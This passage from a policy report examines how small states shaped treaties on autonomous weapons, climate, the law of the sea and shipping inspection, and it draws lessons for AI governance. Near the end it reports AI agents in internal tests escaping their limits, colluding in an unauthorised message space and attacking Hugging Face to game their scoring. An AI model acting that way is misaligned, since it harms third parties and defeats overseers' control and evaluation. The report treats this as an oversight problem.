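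*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the week. Russia began by blocking the agenda. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, but few people in the room seemed to know what that was. The majority gave up the protocol and settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia would not accept them, and both were gone by half past three.

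The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a significant step forward in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both camps have a stake in their verdicts, since a Swiss ambassador chaired the conference and Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

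Since 2023 the experts' mandate had been to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). Their new mandate is to write the instrument itself by a set date. This is progress, though only a little for the CCW, which has discussed the subject for more than a decade and adopted its last protocol in 2003. States have not agreed that the instrument will be binding, and Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028.

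Supporters of a treaty could now do what Canada and Norway did when the CCW talks fell short, and negotiate elsewhere without a veto. Løvold thinks they will have to. They would start with about twice as many governments as the 46 that launched the cluster munitions talks in 2007. But the 2025 withdrawals suggest that countries near Russia, including some of Europe's keenest buyers of drones, would be reluctant to join and give up a weapon that Russia is developing.

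### What made the difference, and what holds for AI

Ireland succeeded because the superpowers came to want what it had proposed. The great powers also want the same thing on a few AI issues. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and no great power wants terrorists to design a virus with a chatbot. A small state that drafted good wording on either issue could do much the same as Aiken did. The great powers do not share an interest in limiting the training of the most capable models, because the United States and China each think a lead in AI will make them stronger.

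Bans that the great powers did not join worked best for weapons that armies could do without. In this respect, frontier AI looks much more like the nuclear deterrent than the landmine, and autonomous weapons are becoming harder to give up as armies learn from the war in Ukraine what drones can do. The landmine ban also benefited from the participation of countries that produced mines. The Netherlands could bring its control over chipmaking machines to an AI treaty, while Austria and New Zealand could contribute only votes and diplomats.

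Mines and cluster bombs are also objects that inspectors can count and destroy. A drone may need only a software update to start choosing its own targets, and a government could reverse the change before an inspector arrived. Model weights are even easier to hide. Campaigners can instead ask for rules on conduct, such as who must approve a strike, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an army obeys them.

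Small states can meet one condition on their own by setting up a forum without a veto. The Ottawa and Oslo processes showed that a few governments with a conference budget can write a treaty in little more than a year. Such a treaty binds only the states that join, but one on military AI could still be worth having. A ban among 100 states would put more pressure on other states that used the weapons, as the cluster munitions ban did on Saudi Arabia over its use of them in Yemen.

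Small states have a more encouraging record on leaks. Malaysia and the Emirates tightened their laws after the Khan affair, as Security Council Resolution 1540 required. Every permanent member had voted for the resolution, and help was available to countries that lacked the means to comply. Small states would probably accept a similar duty to check who buys or rents AI chips, and some would need the same help. But Resolution 1540 addressed a danger that the United States, Russia and China all feared. American chip controls are aimed at China, which would veto them in the Council, and a host state that enforces them has to take a side, which Malaysia did not have to do when it pursued nuclear smugglers.

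## Small states in climate and shipping rules

Finland could respond to a more threatening Russia by leaving the landmine ban and buying mines. The Marshall Islands, whose land averages about two metres above sea level, has no comparable defence against global warming. It emits almost none of the gases responsible, so it can protect itself only by changing what larger countries do. Low-lying states have therefore worked harder on climate rules than small states have on almost anything else. Some of them, including the Marshall Islands, also earn money by registering foreign ships, which critics have long treated as the textbook case of selling lax rules.

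### How 1.5 °C got into the Paris Agreement

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), founded in 1990, negotiates for about 40 island and low-lying coastal countries. By the late 2000s most governments in the UN climate talks had settled on a goal of limiting warming to 2 °C above pre-industrial levels. AOSIS wanted to keep warming below 1.5 °C, because it expected 2 °C to make some of its members uninhabitable. More than 100 countries had rallied behind its slogan, "1.5 to Stay Alive", by the Copenhagen summit of 2009, according to Common Dreams (2015).

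The large emitters wrote 2 °C into the Copenhagen accord, and the islands got only a promise to consider 1.5 °C later. Governments turned that promise into a formal review for 2013 to 2015, which brought negotiators together with scientists from the UN's climate panel. The experts concluded in their 2015 report that 2 °C was not a safe level and that governments should try to stay well below it. Benjamin and Thomas (2016), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, trace the convoluted route by which the review's outcome led to the recognition of 1.5 °C in Paris.

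Every government had to accept the Paris text, so the islands also needed allies among the large emitters. Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, began sounding out countries in July 2015 about an alliance of rich and poor, one of the country's negotiators told Climate Home News. The result was the High Ambition Coalition, though its origin is disputed. The EU's climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, called it a "masterplan" from Brussels. In BusinessGreen's *EU Climate Commissioner*, he recalls co-chairing an early meeting with Norway's minister, attended by a dozen countries including Grenada, Saint Lucia and the Gambia. IIED's *A symbolic victory on 1.5 degrees for LDC Group in Paris* credits the name to the American envoy, Todd Stern.

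In the second week of the Paris summit, the EU and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries announced shared demands, and the United States joined them on 9 December. By then, serious negotiators had almost stopped discussing 1.5 °C. The World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015) attributes the target's return to the American decision to join, which came with pledges of hundreds of millions of dollars for vulnerable countries. The United States was content with 2 °C as the core goal and would accept a mention of 1.5 °C. Canada, Australia and Brazil followed, and ministers from rich polluting countries walked into the final session beside de Brum.

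Under the Paris Agreement, governments commit to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue "efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C". They must also update their national targets every five years, a rule that de Brum called "the beating heart of the Paris agreement", according to Scientific American's *Glimmers of a Climate Deal Emerge in Paris*.

The islands got the 1.5 °C goal but lost a legal claim to compensation, at least under that treaty. According to Washington Monthly, rich countries used the coalition to divide the developing world, where China, India, South Africa and Brazil opposed the goal while many poorer countries wanted it. The same developing countries were demanding more money and strong language on "loss and damage", meaning harm that poor countries can no longer prevent. The final decision recognises loss and damage but adds that this provides no basis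 for claiming compensation.

It was still an achievement, and it went further than Aiken's on nuclear weapons, because the great powers did not want what the islands asked for. But the number survived only after the United States agreed to it in a weak form.

### Vanuatu goes to court

In 2019, law students from the Pacific islands studying in Vanuatu proposed asking the International Court of Justice what the law obliges states to do about climate change. The UN General Assembly can put a question to the court by majority vote, so no great power can veto it. Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021, gathered a core group of 18 countries to draft the question, and sought sponsors. In March 2023 the Assembly adopted the request without a vote, with the support of more than 130 countries. Ninety-six states argued before the court in December 2024.

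All fifteen judges agreed on the opinion of 23 July 2025. They treated 1.5 °C as the agreed temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, relying partly on decisions that governments had made at later climate summits. Within ten years, a figure that Washington had agreed only to mention had become the goal. The judges also held that customary law requires every state to take serious steps against climate harm, whether or not it belongs to the climate treaties. Granting licences or subsidies for fossil fuels can breach that duty, and a state damaged by a breach may be owed compensation if it can prove a sufficiently direct causal link.

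This reopened part of what the islands had given up in Paris. It also matters for the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 but cannot leave customary law in the same way. The opinion is advisory, though, so no court can make the United States pay based on it. Any effect will come through national courts.

### Emissions after Paris

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 35 billion tonnes in 2015 to about 38 billion in 2025. The year 2024 was the first to average more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. One year above that level does not breach the Paris goal because scientists measure warming over 20 years, but COP Universities Alliance calls a breach imminent even on that measure. The November 2026 climate summit in Turkey failed, and that month was the hottest November on record, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision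 on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

There is some evidence that conduct did change. Fossil emissions grew by about 0.8 percent a year in the decade after Paris, against 1.9 percent in the decade before. The UN Environment Programme put expected warming this century at 3 to 3.5 °C when governments signed the agreement and at 2.8 °C under the policies of 2025. The 1.5 °C goal probably contributed. Governments at Paris asked the UN's climate panel to report on it, and the 2018 report popularised the aim of net-zero emissions by about 2050, which most large economies then adopted in some form. However, solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper, mostly because of Chinese factories and German subsidies, which AOSIS had little to do with.

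The island states changed the text completely, the stated targets a good deal, and emissions somewhat. An AI safety campaign that judged its success by counting signatures would measure only the change in the text.

### Malta, Singapore and the law of the sea

In November 1967 Malta's UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, told the General Assembly that new technology would soon let rich countries mine and arm the deep seabed. Malta had been independent for three years and had about 300,000 people. Pardo proposed a treaty to make the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind", with the profits going first to poor countries. The Assembly accepted the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, and in 1973 governments began negotiating a treaty on every use of the sea.

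Tommy Koh of Singapore took over as president of the conference in 1981, after the death of his Sri Lankan predecessor. The Reagan administration had just announced that it wanted to reopen the chapter on mining. Koh looked for a compromise until the last days, failed, and let the conference vote. On 30 April 1982 it adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea by 130 votes to 4, with the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela against.

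The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was a package that members had to accept whole. Coastal states got territorial waters of 12 nautical miles and economic zones of 200, while naval and trading powers got free passage through straits. Singapore is a port on one of the world's busiest straits and has no room for a 200-mile zone, so it badly wanted free passage. The US Navy wanted it too, and still follows the navigation rules although the United States never joined the treaty.

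The mining rules kept most industrial countries out of the treaty until a 1994 agreement removed the terms they disliked most, such as compulsory transfers of technology. The treaty now has about 170 members. Pardo was disappointed because the 200-mile zones put much of the wealth he meant everyone to share under national control. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, bypassing the UN authority that the treaty set up. Malta and Singapore shaped a treaty that governs most of what happens at sea, but the United States, which has not joined, has followed only the parts that suit it.

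### How a flag of convenience works

Every ship needs a nationality, and under the 1982 convention each country decides for itself which ships may fly its flag. On the high seas only the flag state can normally enforce rules on board. The convention calls for a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but nobody enforces that requirement.

A Greek owner can form a company in Liberia, register a tanker in its name, pay a fee based on the ship's size and hire a crew from the Philippines. Liberia charges no tax on what the ship earns abroad. A private firm in Virginia runs Liberia's register, and another firm there runs the Marshall Islands' register. Classification societies, which are private companies paid by the shipowner, usually carry out the technical surveys.

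At the start of 2025, Liberia's ship register held roughly 17 percent of the world fleet by carrying capacity, Panama's 15 percent and the Marshall Islands' 13 percent. The three countries have about 10 million people between them. A register earns money from each ship, but a wreck usually pollutes another country's coast. This mismatch between who profits and who is harmed fits the weak-link view.

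In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found a "race to the middle" in shipping standards, rather than the continuing decline that would be expected if owners simply went wherever rules were weakest. New ship registers often opened with very low standards, but the established ones joined more international agreements over time and enforced them better, though they rarely caught up with the strictest traditional flags. The pressure came from outsiders who could shut ships out of something valuable. Port inspectors were the most important of these, but trade unions also organised dockers to refuse to handle ships whose crews had no acceptable contract.

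### Inspection in port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker flying the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France had no say over the ship's upkeep before it ran aground. In January 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Eight of the 14 countries had fewer than 10 million people at the time.

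They wrote no new safety rules. They agreed to enforce existing treaties on every ship that entered their ports, even if its flag state had not joined those treaties. Otherwise owners could have escaped the rules by choosing a flag that had signed nothing. In its current form, inspection works like this:

1. A shared database gives each ship a risk rating based on its type and age, its own record, and the records of its flag, its operator and its classification society. Inspectors see high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ships every two or three years.
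2. An inspector boards, checks the certificates and walks through the ship. If the papers look wrong or the ship looks neglected, a more detailed inspection follows.
3. The owner must correct small faults by a deadline. If the ship is clearly dangerous, the inspector detains it until the owner has paid for repairs.
4. The result goes into the database, where it affects the ship's next rating and its flag's record.
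5. Ships with poor flags and repeated detentions lose access to every port in the region, at first for a few months.

From the late 1990s the authorities sorted flags into white, grey and black lists with a statistical test. They took 7 percent as the acceptable rate of detention. For a flag with N inspections over three years, the limits on the number of detentions were

black above 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

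white below 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag with 1,000 inspections went on the black list if it had 84 detentions and on the white list if it had 56. The square root allows for luck, so that a few unlucky visits do not put a flag on the black list. It also means that a flag with only 30 inspections could not reach the white list even with no detentions, because its lower limit was below zero.

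With a public list, each ship's condition affects the whole register. Suppose a mediocre ship has a 10 percent chance of detention at each inspection, and each detention costs it 100,000 dollars in lost earnings. Under a blacklisted flag, with two inspections a year, it loses an average of 20,000 dollars a year. Under a good flag, with one inspection every two years, it loses 5,000. In this invented example, the owner has a clear reason to switch to the better flag, even for a higher fee. The better register has a reason to refuse the ship or make its owner repair it, because each detention threatens the rating that its other customers pay for.

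This worked without any flag state having to show leadership. Panama was on the black list in the early 2000s and reached the white list about a decade later, although it slipped to grey in 2023. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now advertise their good inspection records to attract shipowners. Countries without such a business to protect tend to close their registers to foreign ships. Tonga did so in 2002, after the Israeli navy caught a foreign ship on its register carrying weapons, and Cambodia did so in 2016.

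Safety also improved, though port inspections were only part of the reason. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. After the *Exxon Valdez* disaster, the United States required double hulls on tankers, and insurers and oil companies became more selective about ships. The American law also relied on ports, since it applied to any tanker delivering oil to the United States.

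### Tankers with false flags

Port inspection constrains only ships that need to use the inspectors' ports. Since 2022 hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia in defiance of Western sanctions, and others carry oil from Iran. Under Western pressure, genuine registers, including Panama's, removed many of these ships. Some owners then turned to false registries, businesses that sell certificates in a country's name without its knowledge. These businesses have used the names of countries including landlocked Eswatini. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, which tracks the trade, counted 113 tankers carrying Russian oil under false flags in the first nine months of 2025.

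A false flag defeats this mechanism. A fake register has no reputation to protect, and the country whose flag the ship flies collects no fee and has nobody to discipline. European coastal states see tankers under false flags pass within sight of their shores without entering port.

A ship without a real nationality loses the protection of a flag, and any country's warships may stop it at sea to check its status. Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* in April 2025 after finding that it had no valid flag, and inspectors listed about 40 faults before it left. But stopping ships one by one with a navy is slow and risks a clash with Russia, whereas inspecting a ship already docked in a port such as Rotterdam is routine.

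### The Marshall Islands on both sides

The Marshall Islands earns part of its income from registering ships, yet it will probably suffer more than almost anywhere from their emissions. Shipping produces nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. Subramanian (2025), in *The United States Is Trying to Sink Global Shipping’s Climate Pact*, recounts how de Brum explained in 2015 why the country could not fix this alone. If one register refuses a ship, owners "simply jump to another registry." De Brum therefore argued that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, should set one rule for all ships, though a haven could use the same reasoning as an excuse for doing nothing.

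In 2018 the IMO adopted a goal of at least halving shipping emissions by 2050. In their *Proposal for IMO to establish a universal mandatory greenhouse gas levy* (2021), Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands asked that every ship pay 100 dollars a tonne by 2025, with increases at five-yearly reviews. They admitted that this was too low, since the evidence pointed to 250 to 300 dollars by 2030. They opposed exemptions, even for poor countries, because exemptions would make the levy less effective. Talks on pricing had collapsed in 2013 over how to protect states that would suffer from it, so the two governments proposed to compensate those states from the revenue. Part of the money would go to climate-vulnerable countries and part to research on cleaner fuels.

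The levy also suited the Marshall Islands as a flag state. Ships would pay on the fuel they bought, whatever flag they flew, so owners could not avoid the charge by moving to another registry. The government could therefore ask for a strict rule without losing ships to Panama.

According to Islands Business' *RMI, Solomons make a ‘lonely case’ for carbon price on shipping*, most big emerging economies at first opposed the two countries' proposal, while the Europeans liked carbon pricing but would not endorse this version. Opinion later shifted considerably. In 2023 the IMO agreed to aim for net-zero emissions by about 2050, and in April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16.

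The framework sets two limits on the emissions of a ship's fuel per unit of energy, both tightening from 2028. A ship that missed the stricter limit would pay 100 dollars for each excess tonne, and one that also missed the looser limit would pay 380 dollars for each tonne beyond it. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries. The framework was far weaker than the levy, because ships would pay only for the excess. Most Pacific states abstained. Hilton Kendall, the Marshall Islands' transport minister, told RNZ (2025) that rich countries were asking the islands to pay for their technology while leaving them behind. The Cook Islands was one of only two Pacific island states to approve the text, according to the Cook Islands Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

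The framework was due for adoption in October 2025, but the United States threatened its supporters with sanctions, port fees and the exclusion of their ships from American ports. It was using port control, which had earlier raised safety standards, to stop a new standard. gCaptain reports that Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia called the vote. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) gives the result as 57 to 49 in favour, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Several Pacific states that had abstained in April now backed the framework as better than nothing. The Marshall Islands' envoy, Albon Ishoda, wrote in a statement printed by the Island Times that the Pacific had been "ignored, bullied, threatened, cornered, sidelined and harassed".

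In April 2026 the Marshall Islands' ship register and its government took different positions on the framework. On 21 April the register joined those of Liberia and Panama, along with shipping companies, in a letter urging the IMO to consider alternatives, published as the Liberian Registry's *Industry Coalition Letter in Support of Pursuing Alternative Proposals* (2026). At the IMO meeting that began six days later, the government was one of 55 that spoke in favour of the framework, while 51 wanted to reopen it, according to a campaigners' statement in Sea and Job. The firm that runs the register earns its income from shipowners, while the government has to protect the country from rising seas. The country may benefit from having both positions represented, but other delegations could reasonably ask which one to believe.

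Liberia and Panama went further and, with Argentina, proposed a fuel standard without a fund or any collection of revenue (Lin 2026). Their position counts for more than two votes because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The three big registers have nearly half of the world's tonnage between them, so three small countries acting together can come close to blocking a climate rule with ships that foreigners own.

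The talks resumed in London in late November 2026 and ended on 4 December without adopting anything. Delegates left with a three-page outline, and nothing can take effect before 2030, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Large flag states had joined the American and Saudi opposition. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) finds the outline weaker than the framework in several ways. The outline replaces the two limits with one that would split in two at an unspecified date, and it leaves the new targets open. It also lets companies meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. One delegate expected small islands to be the last to benefit, because investors would choose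 profitable projects.

Members will meet again in April and October 2027. According to Ship & Bunker's *Pacific Island States Consider Approaching International Judicial Bodies Over NZF Delays* (2026), Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said that his country and others were considering approaching the International Court of Justice and the law of the sea tribunal. He also said that Tuvalu would revive the levy proposal if efforts to dismantle the framework continued.

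Since 2024 the EU has charged large ships, whatever flag they fly, for carbon emissions on voyages that touch its ports. It counts all emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of those on voyages to or from elsewhere. Shipping companies had to pay for 40 percent of the counted emissions for 2024 and 70 percent for 2025, and must pay for all of them from 2026. In 2021 the Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands had warned that a "patchwork quilt" of regional rules would be a poor substitute for a universal one. So far only regional rules have made shipowners pay for their emissions, and they do so through ports. Lin notes that the United States wants any future IMO rule to exclude regional carbon charges.

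### What port inspection would look like for AI

Port inspectors have leverage over a ship's owner only if the port offers something the owner wants and can't easily get elsewhere. For an AI developer, that could be access to customers or to the data centre that runs its model. An AI equivalent of the Paris Memorandum on port inspections would be a group of countries that test any advanced model before their hospitals, banks and ministries may use it, wherever its developer is based. No country could then attract developers by promising to shield them from the tests.

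The rest could follow the shipping model fairly closely. Agencies would share their results and check developers with a history of incidents more heavily than those with clean records. A model that failed would lose access to every member's market until the developer had fixed it, a penalty that would be easier to enforce than a permanent ban because it is milder. The members could also publish each developer's record. Singapore's plan for sharing lessons from AI incidents would supply some of the data. A country of five million could run part of such a system, as Norway and Ireland did from the start of the Paris system.

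Ship inspectors had two advantages that AI inspectors would lack. The first was that lifeboats and hulls have detailed international standards, and an inspector can see whether a lifeboat works. AI models have no comparable standards, and a test finds only the faults that the tester thought to look for. The second was that the Paris members controlled most of the ports of western Europe, so shipowners could not easily avoid them. A developer could easily skip a few small countries with strict tests. A larger group might face a reaction like the American one to the shipping framework if the United States saw the group's tests as a tax on American companies.

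Timing is another difficulty. A badly maintained ship may sink before it is inspected, but inspectors will usually see the same company's next ship. With frontier AI, some of the worst dangers could arise in the developer's laboratory, before the model is offered for sale. A state hosting the data centre could inspect earlier than one at the point of sale, if it had the right to request information and the skill to understand it.

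Some AI users can evade oversight as tankers with false flags do. They can download an open-weight model or steal a closed one and run it on private machines, or they can rent chips through a front company, using documents that hide the real customer. None of them needs to sell anything in the countries that do the testing.

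## What small states' AI diplomacy has changed so far

Small states have so far produced advice, research plans and declarations, but no group of countries yet inspects AI models the way port officials inspect ships. The declarations have become bolder, and by November 2026 they included a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to build ways of shutting down their models.

### The first texts

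In September 2024, during the UN's Summit of the Future, Singapore and Rwanda published the *AI Playbook for Small States*. They wrote it with members of the Digital Forum of Small States, an offshoot of the UN's Forum of Small States, and it collects those countries' experience of using and governing AI with few specialists and little money. The playbook is non-binding. A ministry in a small country can use it to see how a similar country wrote its rules, but it deals only with AI that others build. Leicht, who thinks weaker states should prepare for AI and stop trying to steer its developers, would have little reason to object to it.

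In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on which AI safety research the world needs most. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that May, divides the work into judging how dangerous a system is, building systems that do what their designers intend, and keeping control of systems after release, for example by monitoring them.

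The participants argued that rivals can cooperate on some safety research because it gives no competitor an edge. If a Chinese group finds a better way to measure whether a model could help someone make a virus, an American company can use it and lose nothing. Progress in this kind of research depends mostly on the best single effort, so a meeting that spreads results is useful even if it can't make anyone do the work. But the Consensus provided no funding, and the laboratories were already studying most of the topics, so its effect is hard to trace.

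Small states also did much of the drafting at the United Nations. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on how the two would work, and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the research every year without recommending policies. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, with the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador as chairs, and the second for New York in 2027. Each Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its chairs.

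These limits were necessary for agreement, as they were in the cyber working group that Singapore chaired. The Assembly appointed the 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. By June the panel was issuing warnings about AI, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel will probably outlast the other texts because it has members and a yearly deadline and needs no new signatures. But its experts depend largely on what the laboratories choose to publish.

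### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The call followed an incident in July, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests broke out of their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

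Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into the attack by OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them joined an unauthorised shared message space, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert, traced the attack to its own agents the next day and announced the connection on 21 July.

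The signatories of the Call made three requests, which the President of the Republic of Finland published in full:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
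3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the Call, but no signatory promised a law requiring testing. The leaders asked to "explore" an institution, so *The Straits Times* overstated their request when it said they called for binding international oversight. Perspektif is right that the text creates no binding duties by itself.

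The request for testing before release also has a gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so required testing would not have prevented the incident that gave the Call its urgency. Preventing it would have required rules on how companies contain models inside the laboratory, which the signatories did not ask for.

The first two requests were not new for some countries. Eight of the 20 that signed at the launch belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents, though enforcement has been slow. The third request, under which a model's abilities would trigger a meeting of states, is newer.

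### Who signed it

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the official count at the launch as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, though her signature does not commit individual EU members.

| Population | Countries that signed on 21 September |
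|---|---|
| Under 10 million | Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway, Singapore |
| Over 10 million | Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Netherlands, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

France joined two days later. Perspektif found that the list had 26 countries by 25 September. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland were among those that had not joined. On 2 November, Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the number at about 30.

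The signatories are an unusual mix. Australia is a close American ally, South Africa belongs to BRICS with China and Russia, and Kazakhstan borders both. Neither the United States nor China could easily have collected these signatures for its own text, as the norm-setter view would predict.

The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Singapore also host data centres, but none of the Call's requests mentions data centres or chips. The Emirates could sign without changing who uses the computers on their territory.

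### A convention and a reporting pilot

Five days after the launch, Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He named the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models for a new institution, Garekar reported. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework in his UN speech.

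Governments and companies use the International Telecommunication Union to agree on technical standards and radio frequencies, and even rivals take part because they all want calls to cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Most countries accept inspections because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges them to, but the treaty does not impose the same inspections on the five nuclear powers it recognises. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect most countries but not the United States or China.

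The Canadian think tank CIGI had proposed a convention before the speech, in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. It argued that dangers such as loss of control cross borders, so a government may be unable to keep its citizens safe without help from others. The climate precedent suggests that binding duties would be slow to follow. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and the first binding cuts in emissions took effect in 2005, without the United States. At the same pace, an AI convention adopted tomorrow would lead to its first binding duties in about 2039.

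Balakrishnan said it was too late for a halt because of the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake. So Singapore gave up the strongest demand before any negotiation began. This probably makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to listen, though people who want a pause would say it concedes the main point.

On 28 October, 22 countries and the European Commission met by video at the invitation of Norway and Finland. Prime Minister Wong noted that what people know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers, while the hospitals, banks and governments that use the models see failures and near misses. Many of these fall outside existing reporting rules. Under the pilot he proposed, as AsiaOne describes it, interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to share. They would then set up a secure way to exchange the information, learn what goes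 wrong, and only then consider a wider system. He also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions each take on one practical task.

Wong's model was aviation, where airlines and authorities study near misses as well as crashes. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation, even if the manufacturer is American or French, and the manufacturer's country takes part. A small state therefore has a right to the evidence. If an AI model fails in a Singapore hospital, the government can examine the hospital's records, but it has no similar right to the developer's, and the pilot would not give it one. The pilot could still reveal patterns that no single customer would notice, such as the same failure in five countries.

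### The Paris declaration

President Macron hosted the next meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft. France is not a small state, but Norway and Finland signed the Paris declaration, which lists the Call among the efforts it builds on.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments among its first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four research and civil-society groups and ten companies also signed. Three of the companies are large American firms, and the other seven are Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

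A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four of these nine countries have fewer than 10 million people. The Dutch list omitted Sakana AI, a Japanese company, perhaps by mistake.

According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Singapore and the Emirates, which had signed the Call, are not on either list.

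The published texts also differ on verification. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version has the same sentence without verification. Canada may have posted an earlier draft, but verification is the item on that list that rivals find hardest to accept.

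Much of the declaration repeats earlier promises, especially those that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

| Subject | Earlier promises, requests and laws | What the Paris signatories added |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | The Call: mandatory testing and independent evaluation | Test results in a standard format and a public collection, without the word "mandatory" |
| Dangerous models | Seoul: companies set their own risk limits and promised not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep within them | Shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use, but no limits |
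| Incidents | The Call: shared reporting; laws in California and the EU | Agreement that better reporting is valuable, and a plan to explore whether a joint mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Protection in California and EU law | A promise by governments to offer confidential channels |
| Open-weight models | Little | Developers' acknowledgement that removing a model's safeguards is a risk |

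The shutdown promise is the most important addition because it covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the companies promised to have shutdown mechanisms without saying when they would use them. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The Seoul promises, which Google and Meta had signed, went further on risk limits.

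The developers also promised to support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company could probably keep this promise without changing what it already does.

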